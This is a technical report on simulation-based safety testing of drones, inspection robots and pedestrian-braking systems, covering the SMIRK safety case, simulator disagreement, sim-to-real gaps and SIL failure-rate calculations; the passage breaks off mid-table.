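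Detectors have scored worse on better datasets. In *AquaSense-ICS*, a classifier reached a macro-F1 score (the average of the F1 scores for all classes) of 97.6% when its developers divided the data at random. The score fell to 34.1% when the classifier was trained on earlier data and tested on later data. A random division puts neighbouring moments of one recording into both training and test data, much like using the same bearing in both. With the stricter divisions, no model beat the 46.5% scored by always giving the same answer. The dataset contains only eight hours of real measurements, and its label for water quality never changes, so it cannot be used to test whether a detector would notice unsafe water.

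## Drones and inspection robots: simulated tests built from field recordings

Testers of water-plant detectors can change a few values in a recording and rerun the detector, but this does not work for a moving robot, because its movements affect what its sensors record. If an obstacle added to a drone's flight log had been there during the flight, the drone would have turned earlier and its camera would have recorded different pictures from then on. The tester has to rebuild the original scene in a simulator, check that the simulated robot behaves as the real one did, and only then change the scene.

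The method comes from drone tests, which were not done in factories but are unusually well documented. *Simulation-Based Testing and Runtime Monitoring for Autonomous Robotic Systems* (MazraehKhatiri, 2026), a doctoral thesis at the Università della Svizzera italiana, describes these tests and their later use on a legged robot that inspects industrial plants. MazraehKhatiri publishes as Sajad Khatiri and first reported the drone experiments in a 2023 paper with Sebastiano Panichella and Paolo Tonella.

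### Rebuilding a real flight

The drone runs PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, with an add-on that uses computer vision to steer around obstacles. In simulation, the same autopilot receives artificial sensor data from the physics simulator Gazebo. The real flight was an automatic mission in an empty car park, past a cargo container 12 metres long and 2.5 metres wide and high.

A search program looks for a simulated obstacle that makes the simulated drone fly the same path as in this flight. Replaying the logged commands in the simulator would not reproduce the flight, because the real and simulated drones differ physically and the surroundings have unknown effects.

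To compare two paths, the program uses *dynamic time warping*, which pairs up their points in order and adds up the distances between the pairs. For a simulated path $s$ and a real path $t$, the running total is

$$D_{i,j} = d(s_i, t_j) + \min\left(D_{i-1,j},\ D_{i,j-1},\ D_{i-1,j-1}\right)$$

where $d$ is the straight-line distance between point $i$ of one path and point $j$ of the other. The minimum lets one path wait while the other catches up. Suppose the real drone swerves by 0, 2, 4, 2 and 0 metres in successive seconds, and the simulated one by 0, 0, 2, 3, 2 and 0. Compared second by second, the first five readings differ by a total of 7 metres. Dynamic time warping ignores the delay and gives 1, the difference between the two peaks.

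The search works like this:

1. The program picks one kind of change, such as moving, resizing or rotating the obstacle, and tries it in both directions. The first steps are 4 metres or 30 degrees.
2. It simulates each version five times and compares the average path with the log.
3. If a version is better than the best so far, the program keeps it and continues in that direction. After more than five improvements in a row, it doubles the step.
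4. If neither direction helps, it halves the step. When a change stops bringing improvements or has used up its share of the simulations, the program moves on to the next kind of change.

MazraehKhatiri ran ten searches from each of two starting scenes, with a small obstacle on one side of the flight path or the other. The table gives the averages. The largest gap is the *Fréchet distance*, the greatest distance between paired points when the points are paired to make that distance as small as possible.

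| Starting scene | Warping distance, before and after | Largest gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| First | 383.5 → 63.2 | 6.87 m → 1.14 m |
| Second | 116.1 → 59.1 | 2.25 m → 1.05 m |

Two simulated flights through the same scene differ by a warping distance of about 58.5, so the search had little room to improve on this measure. It took about 75 attempts from the first scene and 65 from the second, or roughly three hours for each scene.

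However, the ten searches ended with different obstacles that all produced nearly the same path, so a matching path does not prove that the simulated scene is right. This matters when a tester moves the obstacle, because two obstacles that have the same effect in one position may have different effects in another. The evidence also comes from only one flight past one container.

### Moving an obstacle until the drone crashes

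To find dangerous scenes, the same search maximises a different score:

$$F = -\left(\min_{p}\sum_{o} d(p,o) + 2\min_{p,\,o} d(p,o)\right)$$

Here $p$ stands for the points on the drone's path and $o$ for the obstacles. The first term raises the score when all the obstacles are close to the drone at once. The second term is the closest approach to any one obstacle and counts double. If the drone's closest point to the obstacles is 3 metres from one and 5 metres from the other, the score is −14. If those distances are 1 and 4 metres, the score rises to −7.

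The search began with a scene in which the drone safely passed a block the size of a small building. A second block stood too far away to affect the flight, and the search moved it closer. After about 37 attempts, or four hours, the shortest distance between drone and obstacle had fallen from 3.36 metres to zero. In the final scenes, the drone crashed in 25% of runs and came closer than 1.5 metres to an obstacle in 84%. The thesis attributes these figures to ten runs of one scene, but ten runs cannot produce either percentage, so they are probably averages over several searches.

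The drone hesitated in these scenes and took a different path in each run. If a drone crashes in 25% of runs of a scene, a single run has a 75% chance of passing, so a pass means little unless the tester also records the number of runs.

MazraehKhatiri describes this result as starting from a replicated flight, but the scene with the two blocks was made for the experiment. The drone tests therefore support each half of the method separately, but they don't include a crash found by altering a real flight. All the searches ran in the Gazebo simulator, so it is unknown whether a real drone would hit the same block.

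Other researchers have since tried to improve on this work in a competition that uses the same autopilot and simulator. The first two editions, in 2024 and 2025, attracted 11 programs, some of which used Monte Carlo tree search or large language models. In 2024, a simulated flight earned five points if the drone came within 25 centimetres of an obstacle, but only one if its closest approach was between 1 and 1.5 metres. The 2025 rules limited each program to 20 tests and added a separate score for how much the scenes differ. Without that score, a program could do well with 20 near-copies of the same crash.

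### A legged robot for industrial plants

The Swiss company ANYbotics makes ANYmal, a four-legged robot that inspects industrial plants for leaks, corrosion and overheating. Khatiri, Viña Barrientos and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Research and Practice in Simulation-based Testing of Industrial Robot Navigation Systems*, adapted the drone tests to this robot. They kept the search for difficult scenes but left the reconstruction of real runs to future work. They built the starting scenes by hand, using the company's advice on common problems such as narrow corridors and doorways.

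In a pilot study, the search turned five starting scenes into 429 tests designed to make an experimental navigation program, A, fail. The group then ran a newer program, B, on the same tests and generated another 422 tests against B. A run succeeds if the robot reaches its goal in time without a collision. Failed runs usually end in a timeout or in a safety stop, which happens when the robot gets critically close to an obstacle.

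| Program and tests | Success | Safety stop | Other outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, on tests built against A | 40.3% | 42.2% | 17.5% |
| B, on tests built against A | 71.2% | 7.7% | 21.1% |
| B, on tests built against B | 68.3% | 11.1% | 20.6% |

The first two rows make B look better than it is, because the search had selected scenes where A does badly. Comparing each program on the tests built against it is fairer, and B still wins clearly, by 68.3% to 40.3%. Its advantage comes from fewer safety stops, since the share of other outcomes, presumably mostly timeouts, did not fall.

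MazraehKhatiri takes B's drop from 71.2% to 68.3% as a sign that the search adapted to B and found new weaknesses. With about 400 tests in each suite, a drop of three points could easily be chance. In one of the scenes with boxes, B did better on the tests built against it (89.8%) than on the old ones (69.2%). His explanation fits the results from the L-shaped corridor better, where B's success rate fell from 48.1% to 34.8%.

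### Which failures the engineers accepted as real

ANYbotics then used the method for six months to test its current navigation software and four candidates for the next version. The company kept the results confidential, so the public evidence is a survey of eight of its engineers. On a scale up to 5, they rated the generated scenes 4.3 for realism and 3.6 for difficulty. All eight considered the method effective at finding unknown failures, although only half described themselves as active users.

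The engineers mostly trusted simulated failures from the robot's route planning. They were more doubtful about perception, because the simulated sensors lacked realistic noise and the obstacles were too simple. A plain box in a simulator is easy to detect, so a successful run is weak evidence that the robot's sensing model would detect a thin cable or a glass door.

Field trials of the current software revealed two new types of failure, and the team then generated simulated tests to reproduce them. One engineer reported never having seen a failure that the generated tests had not already shown, but may have meant the period after these tests were added. Tests built after a field failure help engineers find the cause and check the repair, but they are not evidence that the suite would have predicted the failure.

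### What the tests cost

After several months of technical talks and legal agreements, one researcher spent about 80% of their time for three months connecting the test programs to ANYmal, with a meeting every two weeks. The test programs needed only about 600 lines of new code, and much of the work went into understanding the company's software.

A suite of 400 tests takes more than four hours in Gazebo. The group later moved the tests to Isaac Gym, a simulator that runs many robots at once on a graphics processor, where 400 tests take less than ten minutes on a laptop. Engineers use this faster version to test newly trained navigation models before building them into the robot's full software. Two simulators can give different results for the same scene, and engineers still test the most promising models in Gazebo and then on a real robot.

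The extra speed also makes it practical to repeat every test. Engineers record the average collision rate and the share of tests with at least one collision. If 40 of 400 tests each produce one collision in ten runs, the average rate is only 1%, but the share of tests with a collision is 10%. The second figure makes rare failures easier to see, but it rises with the number of runs, so engineers should compare two models only when both have run each test the same number of times.

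### How many past bugs simulation could show

In *Crashing simulated planes is cheap* (2018), Timperley, Afzal and colleagues tested many developers' belief that robot bugs are only discovered in the field. They examined the history of ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot installed in more than a million vehicles, identified 228 bug fixes made before October 2017, and worked out what it takes to trigger each bug. Some bugs may fall into more than one row of the table.

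| What triggers or reveals the bug | Bugs | Share of 228 |
|---|---|---|
| Particular physical hardware | 10 | 4% |
| Several events at the same time | 13 | 6% |
| Surroundings, such as wind or obstacles | 22 | 10% |
| A particular configuration of the software | 81 | 36% |

The ordinary software simulator cannot show the ten hardware bugs. Five are in code written for particular hardware, and one appears only on devices with little memory. The other four affect the vehicle's lights and sounds, which a more detailed simulator could include. Bugs that depend on the surroundings can also be difficult to simulate. Two occur only when a person launches the plane by hand.

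The other 218 bugs, or 96%, do not need physical hardware, but a test suite would not necessarily find them. In one case, a missing line of code meant that a command to open the parachute could also start a motor while the drone was on the ground in its safe state. The bug exists only in versions of the software with the parachute feature. To find it, a tester has to build such a version and send the command while the drone is in that state, which a search that only moves obstacles would never do.

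Timperley and colleagues also based the 96% mostly on reading the code changes, and ran the faulty version only in some cases. The two people who labelled the bugs disagreed on more than 150 of about 1,600 labels, and a third person resolved the disagreements. It was often unclear whether someone had first noticed a bug in the field or in simulation. Simple bugs may also be overrepresented because they are easier to report and fix.

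The ArduPilot result is only partly encouraging for sensing models, because it concerns programming errors, which a simulator can reproduce by running the same code. When a trained model misses a person because of glare, the simulator also has to reproduce the glare. MazraehKhatiri cites a survey in which robot developers listed the simulation gap and the difficulty of reproducing field failures among their main concerns. The survey doesn't necessarily contradict the ArduPilot study, because a small share of bugs can cause a large share of the problems.

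### Synthetic pictures of pressure gauges

An inspection robot also has to recognise the equipment it inspects. In *A Synthetic Dataset for Manometry Recognition in Robotic Applications*, Saraiva, de Souza and colleagues (2025) created synthetic pictures of pressure gauges with support from Petrobras. Their model finds the gauge in a picture but does not yet read the needle.

The group collected about 2,500 real pictures and marked the gauges in them. About 70% of the synthetic pictures are renderings of 3D gauge models with random backgrounds, lighting and camera positions. The rest come from Nvidia's generative model, which extended short real videos with new viewpoints, lighting and motion blur. Rendering 1,000 pictures took about 13 minutes.

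The group trained the same detector on four mixtures of images and tested each version only on real ones. The main score, *mAP*, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the detector finds more gauges, raises fewer false alarms and outlines the gauges more accurately.

| Training pictures | mAP | Gauges missed |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 real | 0.936 | 3.1% |
| 2,500 real, 2,500 synthetic | 0.962 | 2.8% |
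| 2,500 real, 7,500 synthetic | 0.928 | 5.2% |
| 1,250 real, 1,250 synthetic | 0.868 | 6.7% |

Adding an equal number of synthetic pictures to the real ones improved the detector slightly, but adding three times as many made it worse than training on real pictures alone. Saraiva and colleagues write at one point that the larger mixture still beat the real pictures, which contradicts their own figures. They also argue that synthetic pictures partly made up for halving the number of real ones, but to show this they would have needed a detector trained on the 1,250 real pictures alone.

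The experiment does not show whether results on synthetic gauges hold on real ones. The group did not train any version of the detector on synthetic pictures alone, or run a synthetic test whose scores could be compared with those on real pictures. The small gain from the equal mixture may also be partly due to leakage. If the generative model extended videos of gauges that also appear in the test pictures, the training data already included new views of those gauges. The group does not explain in the paper how it separated the videos from the test pictures.

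### Recordings from 41 inspection robots

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Benchmark for Safety Assessment in Industrial Inspection Scenarios*, built their dataset, InspecSafe-V1, from the routine rounds of 41 robots on wheels or rails, without synthetic images. The robots stopped at 2,239 inspection points in tunnels, power facilities, metalworks, oil and gas plants, and coal conveyors, and recorded for 10 to 15 seconds at each stop. Besides ordinary video, the recordings can include thermal video, sound, 3D scans, gas levels, temperature and humidity. The robots collected data by day and night over several months, but at most twice a day at any one point.

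The dataset has 5,013 labelled pictures, each with a description of the scene and a safety level from I (most serious) to IV (no hazard). The level depends on the place, so smoking is Level I in an oil plant but Level III in a tunnel. Hazards appear in 34.9% of the oil and gas pictures but only 0.1% of the metalworks pictures, so the dataset is of little use for measuring missed detections in metalworks.

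The group tested general-purpose *vision-language models*, which answer questions about pictures, on 1,250 of these images. Since 999 of the images show no hazard, a program that always answers "Level IV" would be right 80% of the time, so the types of error are more informative than the accuracy:

- Most false alarms came from glare, reflections, shadows or floating particles. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which newer models have since replaced, reported a hazard in more than 30% of the normal pictures. A robot that visits 100 safe points would raise over 30 false alarms per round at that rate.
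- Some models missed mobile phones, bare hands or missing helmets, often because the object was small or partly hidden.
- GLM-4.6 and some other models mistook coal sites for oil and chemical plants, and so applied the wrong safety rules.

The conditions behind the false alarms are useful to anyone deciding what to include in synthetic inspection images. A tester could recreate some of the recorded scenes in a simulator, including glare and dust, and check whether a model makes the same mistakes on both versions. Neither dataset yet includes matching recorded and simulated scenes.

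Developers who train a model on InspecSafe-V1 should also split the data again, by inspection point or by plant. Liu and colleagues put frames from each inspection point's video in both the training and test sets, which could inflate a newly trained model's score, as shared bearings do in vibration tests. This overlap does not affect the results of the ready-made models, which were not trained on the training set.

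## Pedestrian emergency braking: a safety case built on simulated tests

ANYbotics used a simulator to find failures and then tried its most promising models on the real robot. Swedish researchers instead worked entirely in a simulator to build SMIRK, an emergency braking system for cars that detects pedestrians with radar and a camera. The simulator supplied the training images, the tests and the car. This report includes SMIRK, although it is a road system, because its code, images and complete safety argument are public. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) say they believe the argument was the first of its kind to be fully public for a machine-learning component in driver assistance. Anyone can therefore check its claims against the test results, and one claim does not match them.

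### How SMIRK decides to brake

SMIRK works in five steps:

1. The radar detects an object ahead, and the software calculates the time to a collision if the car and the object keep their speed and direction.
2. If that time is under four seconds, the latest camera picture goes to the sensing model. This is YOLOv5, a widely used neural network that draws boxes around the objects it recognises.
3. If the model reports a pedestrian, a second network checks whether the contents of the box resemble the training pictures. This *out-of-distribution detector* is an autoencoder, like many of the detectors in water plants, and it rejects an object that it cannot rebuild closely enough.
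4. A few rules remove impossible results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air.
5. The car brakes at full power.

The operating domain is deliberately narrow. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road with clear markings, in clear daylight, with clean sensors and no other traffic. There is at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h. The pedestrian must be upright, so a person who has fallen onto the road is outside the domain. At top speed the car covers 78 metres in four seconds, which is just within the 80-metre range used in most of SMIRK's requirements.

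### Safety cases and AMLAS

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Developers of conventional car software can support one with code reviews and with tests that run every part of the code. Borg, Bronson and colleagues (2021) point out in *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* that these methods are inadequate for neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training data rather than from rules written by a programmer.

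In 2021 researchers at the University of York published a method for such components called AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. It has six stages:

1. Decide which of the system's safety requirements depend on the model.
2. Turn them into specific requirements for the model.
3. Write requirements for the data, and collect three separate sets for development, internal testing and verification.
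4. Train the model and check it on the internal test data.
5. Test it on the verification data, which must not have influenced the training in any way.
6. Install the model in the full system and test the system in its operating domain.

Each stage ends with an argument that splits a broad claim into narrower ones until each is supported by a document or a test result. For SMIRK, the broadest claim is that the pedestrian model meets its safety requirements within the operating domain. The full case has 34 items, including requirements, datasets, test logs and a list of known errors. Engineers from one partner company led the verification and took no part in developing the model.

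AMLAS makes missing evidence easier to see, but developers still have to choose the numerical limits. SMIRK's developers took the requirement to find 93% of pedestrians from an example in the AMLAS guidance and checked that it suited their system. They did not derive it from an acceptable number of accidents. The safety case can therefore show that SMIRK meets its limits, but not that they are strict enough for a real road.

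### One chain, from hazard to test result

The group identified two hazards. SMIRK can miss a pedestrian, or it can brake for something else, which the group calls ghost braking. In 2021 they considered ghost braking the main hazard, because a driver can still brake for a pedestrian that SMIRK misses but can't prevent a sudden stop that may cause a rear-end collision. The chain for ghost braking goes like this:

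1. The hazard is that the car brakes hard although no pedestrian is in its way.
2. The system requirement is that SMIRK brakes if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The words "only if" cover ghost braking.
3. The model requirement is to reject objects that do not resemble the training data. A numerical limit goes with it, of at most 0.1 false detections per 100 pictures within 80 metres.
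4. The data requirements call for examples without pedestrians, and any other objects must be of a kind that can appear in the operating domain. The group chose a sphere, a cube, a cone, a pyramid and a cylinder from the simulator's catalogue.
5. In the verification test, the model alone made 0.21 false detections per 100 pictures, twice the limit. With the out-of-distribution detector, the rate fell to 0.015. The group then simulated 26 drives with one of these shapes on a collision course, and SMIRK did not brake in any of them.

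The model had met the limit on the development data, which the group used to set its confidence threshold. But those data contained only cylinders, and cones and pyramids fooled the model in the later tests. This is a good reason to keep some kinds of object out of development altogether.

The fourth step is the weakest. A real car is more likely to meet a deer or a rubbish bin than a smooth pyramid, but the tests include neither deer nor bins. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that using a simulator particularly limits the validity of such negative examples. Real recordings contain countless things that are not pedestrians, while the simulator shows only what someone has scripted. Apart from the pedestrians and shapes, almost nothing changes except the clouds. The cylinder appears in only 0.23% of the development pictures, or roughly 320, yet the group found these pictures essential for teaching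 the model to tell people from shapes. They consider it an open question what simulated negative examples should be required to include.

### Eight simulated people

The pictures with pedestrians show eight figures from the simulator's catalogue. Each figure crosses the road or walks along it in the same 616 scenarios, which combine four speeds with different directions and distances of 10 to 100 metres. The camera takes ten pictures a second from a stationary car. The five shapes have only 20 scenarios each.

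| Dataset | People | Shapes | Pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Man in casual clothes, man in business clothes, woman in business casual clothes | Cylinder | About 139,000 |
| Internal test | Woman in casual clothes, man in business casual clothes | Sphere, cone | 139,526 |
| Verification | Woman in business clothes, child, construction worker | Cube, pyramid | 208,884 |

No pedestrian figure appears in more than one data set, a precaution that many bearing studies neglected. However, the 208,884 verification images show only three figures, so they give little evidence of how the model would handle others.

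The catalogue also limited the choice of figures, because every child in it is a boy and every road worker is a man. The group compared its mix with Swedish accident statistics. Men make up 50% of the figures and 57% of pedestrians killed, while women make up 37.5% of the figures and 31% of those killed. The group deliberately raised the share of women to reduce a possible bias.

### The requirement with two limits

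A detection counts as correct if the area shared by the model's box and the true box is at least half of the total area they cover. A box that covers only a pedestrian's upper body can therefore count as a false detection, even though the vehicle should brake.

| Requirement | Limit | Model alone | With detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
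| False detections per 100 pictures within 80 m | At most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Sequences of five pictures with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% in the requirement, 3% in the results | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The figures in the first row are lower than the true detection rates because the group divided by all pictures, including the roughly 4% without a pedestrian. Among pictures with a pedestrian, the model got 99.9% right on its own and 98.0% with the detector.

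In the last row, the written requirement and the results use different limits. The requirement is that in 99% of sequences the system misses the pedestrian at most once, which allows 1% of sequences to be worse. The results apply a limit of 3%, and the group concludes that SMIRK meets all its requirements. With the detector switched on, SMIRK passes at 3% but would fail at 1%. Without the detector, it would meet this requirement but fail the one on false detections.

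The group also tested the complete system in a moving car. Six factors, such as the pedestrian's starting point and the car's speed, allow 2,430 combinations, but 25 scenarios were enough to include every pair of values. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 but hit the pedestrian in two. In one of these, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 metres per second. The car had hardly slowed when it hit. Both scenarios count as passes because the test only checks whether SMIRK starts to brake. That is a fair test of the sensing model, but it does not measure how well the whole system protects people.

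### The construction worker

The group divided the verification data into slices to see where the model does worse. The table shows the share of pedestrians the model missed in each slice, calculated from the published counts.

| Slice | Missed by the model alone | Missed with the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Closer than 50 m | 0.19% | 3.4% |
| 50 to 80 m | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Running | 1.3% | 3.3% |
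| Walking | 2.4% | 3.5% |
| Partly outside the picture | 16.0% | 21.9% |
| Woman in business clothes | 0.11% | 0.13% |
| Child | 6.1% | 6.4% |
| Construction worker | 0.08% | 3.8% |

The child's high miss rate is mostly due to distance. More than 90% of the misses happened beyond 80 metres, outside the operating domain, where a child is only a few pixels tall. Within 80 metres, SMIRK missed the child in 0.6% of pictures.

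The construction worker is the more serious case. The model alone missed him in 54 pictures, but with the detector the number rose to 2,600. He accounts for 92% of the misses that the detector added, all of them within 50 metres. SMIRK missed him in roughly 9% of the about 29,000 pictures of him at that range. It met the 7% limit only because the results for the other two figures lowered the average. The three people in the training pictures wear casual or business clothes, so the detector probably rejected the worker because his clothes were different from theirs.

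The published list of known errors covers distant children, people partly outside the picture and the detector's poor performance at close range, but not the worker. He is easy to overlook because his slice is labelled "male pedestrians", although he is the only man in the verification data.

Once the detector rejects an object, SMIRK ignores it for the rest of the encounter and leaves the braking to the driver. The worker appears in four of the 25 driving scenarios and in four slightly altered copies, and SMIRK braked in all eight. This is weak evidence, though, since the true failure rate could still be as high as 31%.

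Ignoring unfamiliar objects is defensible in a car with an attentive driver, but a driverless factory truck would have to stop for them. In a factory, an unfamiliar object may well be a worker in protective clothing, so testers should check the detector on every kind of work clothing as thoroughly as they check the model.

### What the developers doubt

Borg and colleagues list several other limitations. They gave all pedestrians one radar signature and all shapes another, and more realistic signatures might have changed the results of the driving tests. The detector could not reliably tell the cylinder from people at close range, so they switched it off for objects less than 10 metres away. They have not systematically examined which parts of the safety case would hold for a real vehicle, but they expect the parts on the data and the installation of the model to change most. They also left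 out deliberate attacks.

The industrial partners were reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability, so the group largely removed the record of who had contributed what. The group accepts that this weakens the work. Concern about liability may also help explain why companies publish so few safety cases.

An AMLAS safety case also includes the claim that the test platform represents the one the system will run on. SMIRK meets this requirement easily because it runs only in the simulator used to test it. The developers of a real truck would need evidence that a pass or failure in simulation predicts the same result on the truck, and two studies show how difficult it can be to get that evidence.

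### The same search in two simulators

*Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues, 2020) compares two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, the second of which was later used for SMIRK. The system tested was PeVi, which warns drivers about pedestrians and served as the model for SMIRK's architecture.

In each simulator, a genetic algorithm varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's starting point, direction and speed to minimise three values: the distance between car and pedestrian, the pedestrian's distance from the warning area in front of the car, and the time to collision. The group ran 40 searches of 150 minutes in each simulator and kept ten scenarios from each. All 800 were collisions or near misses. PeVi failed to detect the pedestrian in 229 of PreScan's 400 scenarios and 236 of Pro-SiVIC's, so the simulators' totals agree closely.

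The group then ran each simulator's scenarios in the other. The table shows the results for the scenarios in which PeVi had missed the pedestrian.

| Result in the other simulator | 229 from PreScan, repeated in Pro-SiVIC | 236 from Pro-SiVIC, repeated in PreScan |
|---|---|---|
| PeVi misses the pedestrian again | 78 (34%) | 212 (90%) |
| Still a near miss or collision, but PeVi detects the pedestrian | 45 (20%) | 0 |
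| Car and pedestrian no longer come close | 106 (46%) | 24 (10%) |

Repeating PreScan tests in Pro-SiVIC changed the results considerably and produced the more dangerous kind of error. PeVi missed the pedestrian in 38 of the 171 scenarios that it had passed in PreScan, whereas none of its 164 passes in Pro-SiVIC became a miss in PreScan. A tester who had repeated only the Pro-SiVIC failures in PreScan would have concluded that the choice of simulator hardly matters.

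At 72 km/h or more, PeVi missed the pedestrian in every scenario that either search had produced. This was the only condition on which the two simulators' results clearly agreed. Otherwise, an engineer would have drawn different conclusions from each simulator. The car's speed best explained the failures in PreScan, while the pedestrian's direction and speed best explained those in Pro-SiVIC.

Borg and colleagues attribute the differences to how the simulators move cars and people and to their ready-made sensor models, although PeVi itself may also contribute. They had simplified the scene to an empty road, but the pedestrian was a man in one simulator and a woman in the other, with different clothes and running styles. About a fifth of the messages from Pro-SiVIC to PeVi were also lost. The group repeated each Pro-SiVIC scenario 20 times to compensate but can't rule out an effect on the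 results.

Some measurements agreed between simulators better than others. The pedestrian's distance from the warning area differed by no more than a metre in almost nine out of ten scenarios. The time to collision, which depends on the simulated sensor, differed by more than 3.5 seconds in 195 of the 400 Pro-SiVIC scenarios. The group therefore recommends using several simulators and basing the search on values that depend little on their sensor models.

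*Two is Better Than One* (2023) tests the first recommendation using lane-keeping software. Combining two general-purpose simulators predicted failures on a digital twin, a simulated copy of the vehicle, better than using either simulator alone. The method prioritizes failures that appear in both simulators, which saves effort on false leads but would have given low priority to 151 of PreScan's 229 failures. For a safety function, a failure in just one simulator still needs an explanation. The digital twin is also a simulation, so the comparison does not show how well the predictions hold for a real car.

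### A small car on a real track

In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) used a real vehicle, a one-sixteenth-scale model car that drove at up to 5 km/h on an 11-metre track. They also copied the car, its camera and the track in a simulator. Three types of neural network steered the car using camera images, and all of them completed 50 laps both on the real track and in the simulator without leaving the road.

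The group then altered the camera images during the drive with 19 effects, such as noise, blur and artificial fog, at five strengths. They also added patterns designed to push the steering to one side. They ran each combination of network, effect and strength for one lap in the simulator and one on the track. The table shows the combined results for the three networks. A lap counted as failed if the car left the road, even briefly.

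| Disturbance | Laps in each setting | Failed in simulation | Failed on the real track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 60 | 75% | 72% |
| Blur | 75 | 72% | 83% |
| Artificial weather | 60 | 93% | 88% |
| Brightness, contrast and colour | 45 | 60% | 84% |
| Lower resolution | 45 | 33% | 22% |
| Patterns designed to mislead | 36 | 89% | 61% |

Stocco and colleagues conclude that ordinary disturbances cause more failures in reality than in simulation. The real car failed only slightly more often, in 206 laps out of 285 compared with 197 for the simulated car. But its failures were more severe, and it left the road for good in 191 laps compared with 152. The gap was widest for disturbances to brightness, contrast and colour. That matters in factories, where light from a loading door or a welding torch can change quickly.

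The designed patterns had the opposite result and never disrupted the real car more than the simulated one. The group suggests that natural noise in real pictures weakens the patterns. They conclude that simulation alone is enough to test such attacks, but 36 laps with one attack method don't support so broad a conclusion. They also added the patterns to the picture by computer, so the test doesn't show how a printed pattern beside the track would affect the car.

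The totals do not show the errors that matter most for safety, which are laps that pass in simulation but fail on the real car. The real car failed 25 (29%) of the 86 laps that the simulated car completed without a failure. To find these laps with less real-world testing, the group measured the network's uncertainty in simulation. They ran the network several times on the same picture with random parts switched off and recorded how much the steering angle varied. Repeating only the passes with above-average uncertainty would have taken 42 real laps instead of 86 and exposed 21 of the 25 failures. In the other four, the car left the road and did not return, so a tester should also repeat a few of the passes with low uncertainty.

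An important weakness of the study is that the group trained separate networks for the simulator and the real car, so part of the gap may come from the networks. The group also ran only one lap per combination in each setting, and another lap might have ended differently. In normal driving, the steering angles in the two settings were statistically indistinguishable, but the cars took measurably different paths, which a comparison of the model's outputs alone would have missed.

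In their Apollo tests, Tian and colleagues ran the same software in the simulator and on a real vehicle, but they repeated only the failures. A stronger test for a factory truck would run one trained model in both settings, repeat each scenario several times, and include passes as well as failures.

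## People detection on machinery: what test evidence is accepted

SMIRK's developers took their 93% limit from an example in a guidance document. Machinery safety standards limit how often a safety function may fail, based on the injury a failure could cause. If a forklift or mobile robot relies on a camera and a sensing model to stop for people, its manufacturer needs evidence that the whole function stays within that limit.

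### How rarely a safety function may fail

A failure is dangerous if it stops the safety function from protecting people, for example if the truck doesn't brake for someone in its path. A false alarm that stops the truck delays work but is not a dangerous failure. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, defines four *safety integrity levels* (SILs), with stricter limits on dangerous failures for greater risks. The table shows the limits for functions that work continuously.

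| Level | Dangerous failures per million hours | Per second, rounded |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 to 10 | $10^{-10}$ to $10^{-9}$ |
| SIL 2 | 0.1 to 1 | $10^{-11}$ to $10^{-10}$ |
| SIL 3 | 0.01 to 0.1 | $10^{-12}$ to $10^{-11}$ |
| SIL 4 | 0.001 to 0.01 | $10^{-13}$ to $10^{-12}$ |

The last column comes from *Safety-critical computer vision*, a survey of attacks on image classifiers by Meyers, Löfstedt and Elmroth (2023). Their rounding makes the limits almost three times stricter than the hourly ones. They consider SIL 1 and 2 generally unacceptable for safety-critical systems, but also give $10^{-9}$ failures per second as the limit for life-threatening situations, which is the upper limit of SIL 1 in their table. The Fraunhofer group's target for the cameras around its robot arm, fewer than 10 dangerous failures per million hours, is also the SIL 1 limit. The examples below use one failure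 per million hours, the upper limit of SIL 2.

Engineers developed these rates for hardware, whose parts wear out or break at random. A sensing model instead misses a person because of what the picture shows, so its failure rate depends on where the truck works.

### Three million hours without a failure

If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate $\lambda$ per hour, the chance of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. As with any run without failures, the 95% limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

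$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad T = \frac{3.0}{\lambda}$$

For one failure per million hours, $T$ is three million hours, or 342 years for a single truck running nonstop. A fleet of 100 trucks that each run 6,000 hours a year would need five years. A single dangerous failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours. Retraining the model could mean starting again, because the earlier hours are evidence about a different model.

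Staged tests can skip the hours when nobody is near the truck, but they still need the same number of encounters. If a truck has to brake for someone twice an hour, a limit of one dangerous failure per million hours allows one miss in two million encounters. Proving that the truck meets this limit takes six million encounters without a miss. At one staged encounter per minute, day and night, that would take more than 11 years.

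The German test for warning cameras uses far fewer trials. A system that passes all 86 of DGUV Test's trials for an unconcealed person could still miss up to 3.4% of people. At two encounters an hour, that would be as many as 68,000 misses per million hours. These cameras only warn an operator, who can still brake, so the trials do not need to establish a miss rate low enough for automatic braking.

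A second safeguard greatly reduces the amount of camera testing needed. If a laser scanner independently stops the truck in 999 of every 1,000 encounters that the camera misses, the camera can be allowed to miss one person in 2,000, and 6,000 encounters without a miss are enough to show that it meets this limit. The calculation fails if the same cause affects both sensors, as a cloud of dust might.

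### From the test suite to the workplace

A test suite with many hard cases gives a much higher miss rate than normal service. To correct for this, testers need the miss rate $p_i$ in each situation and the share $w_i$ of encounters that happen in that situation at the workplace. The overall rate is then

$$p = \sum_i w_i\, p_i$$

Suppose a camera misses 20% of people in dust and 0.1% in clear air. The table shows how strongly its overall miss rate depends on the mix of dusty and clear conditions in the test.

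| Where | Encounters in dust | Calculation | Overall miss rate |
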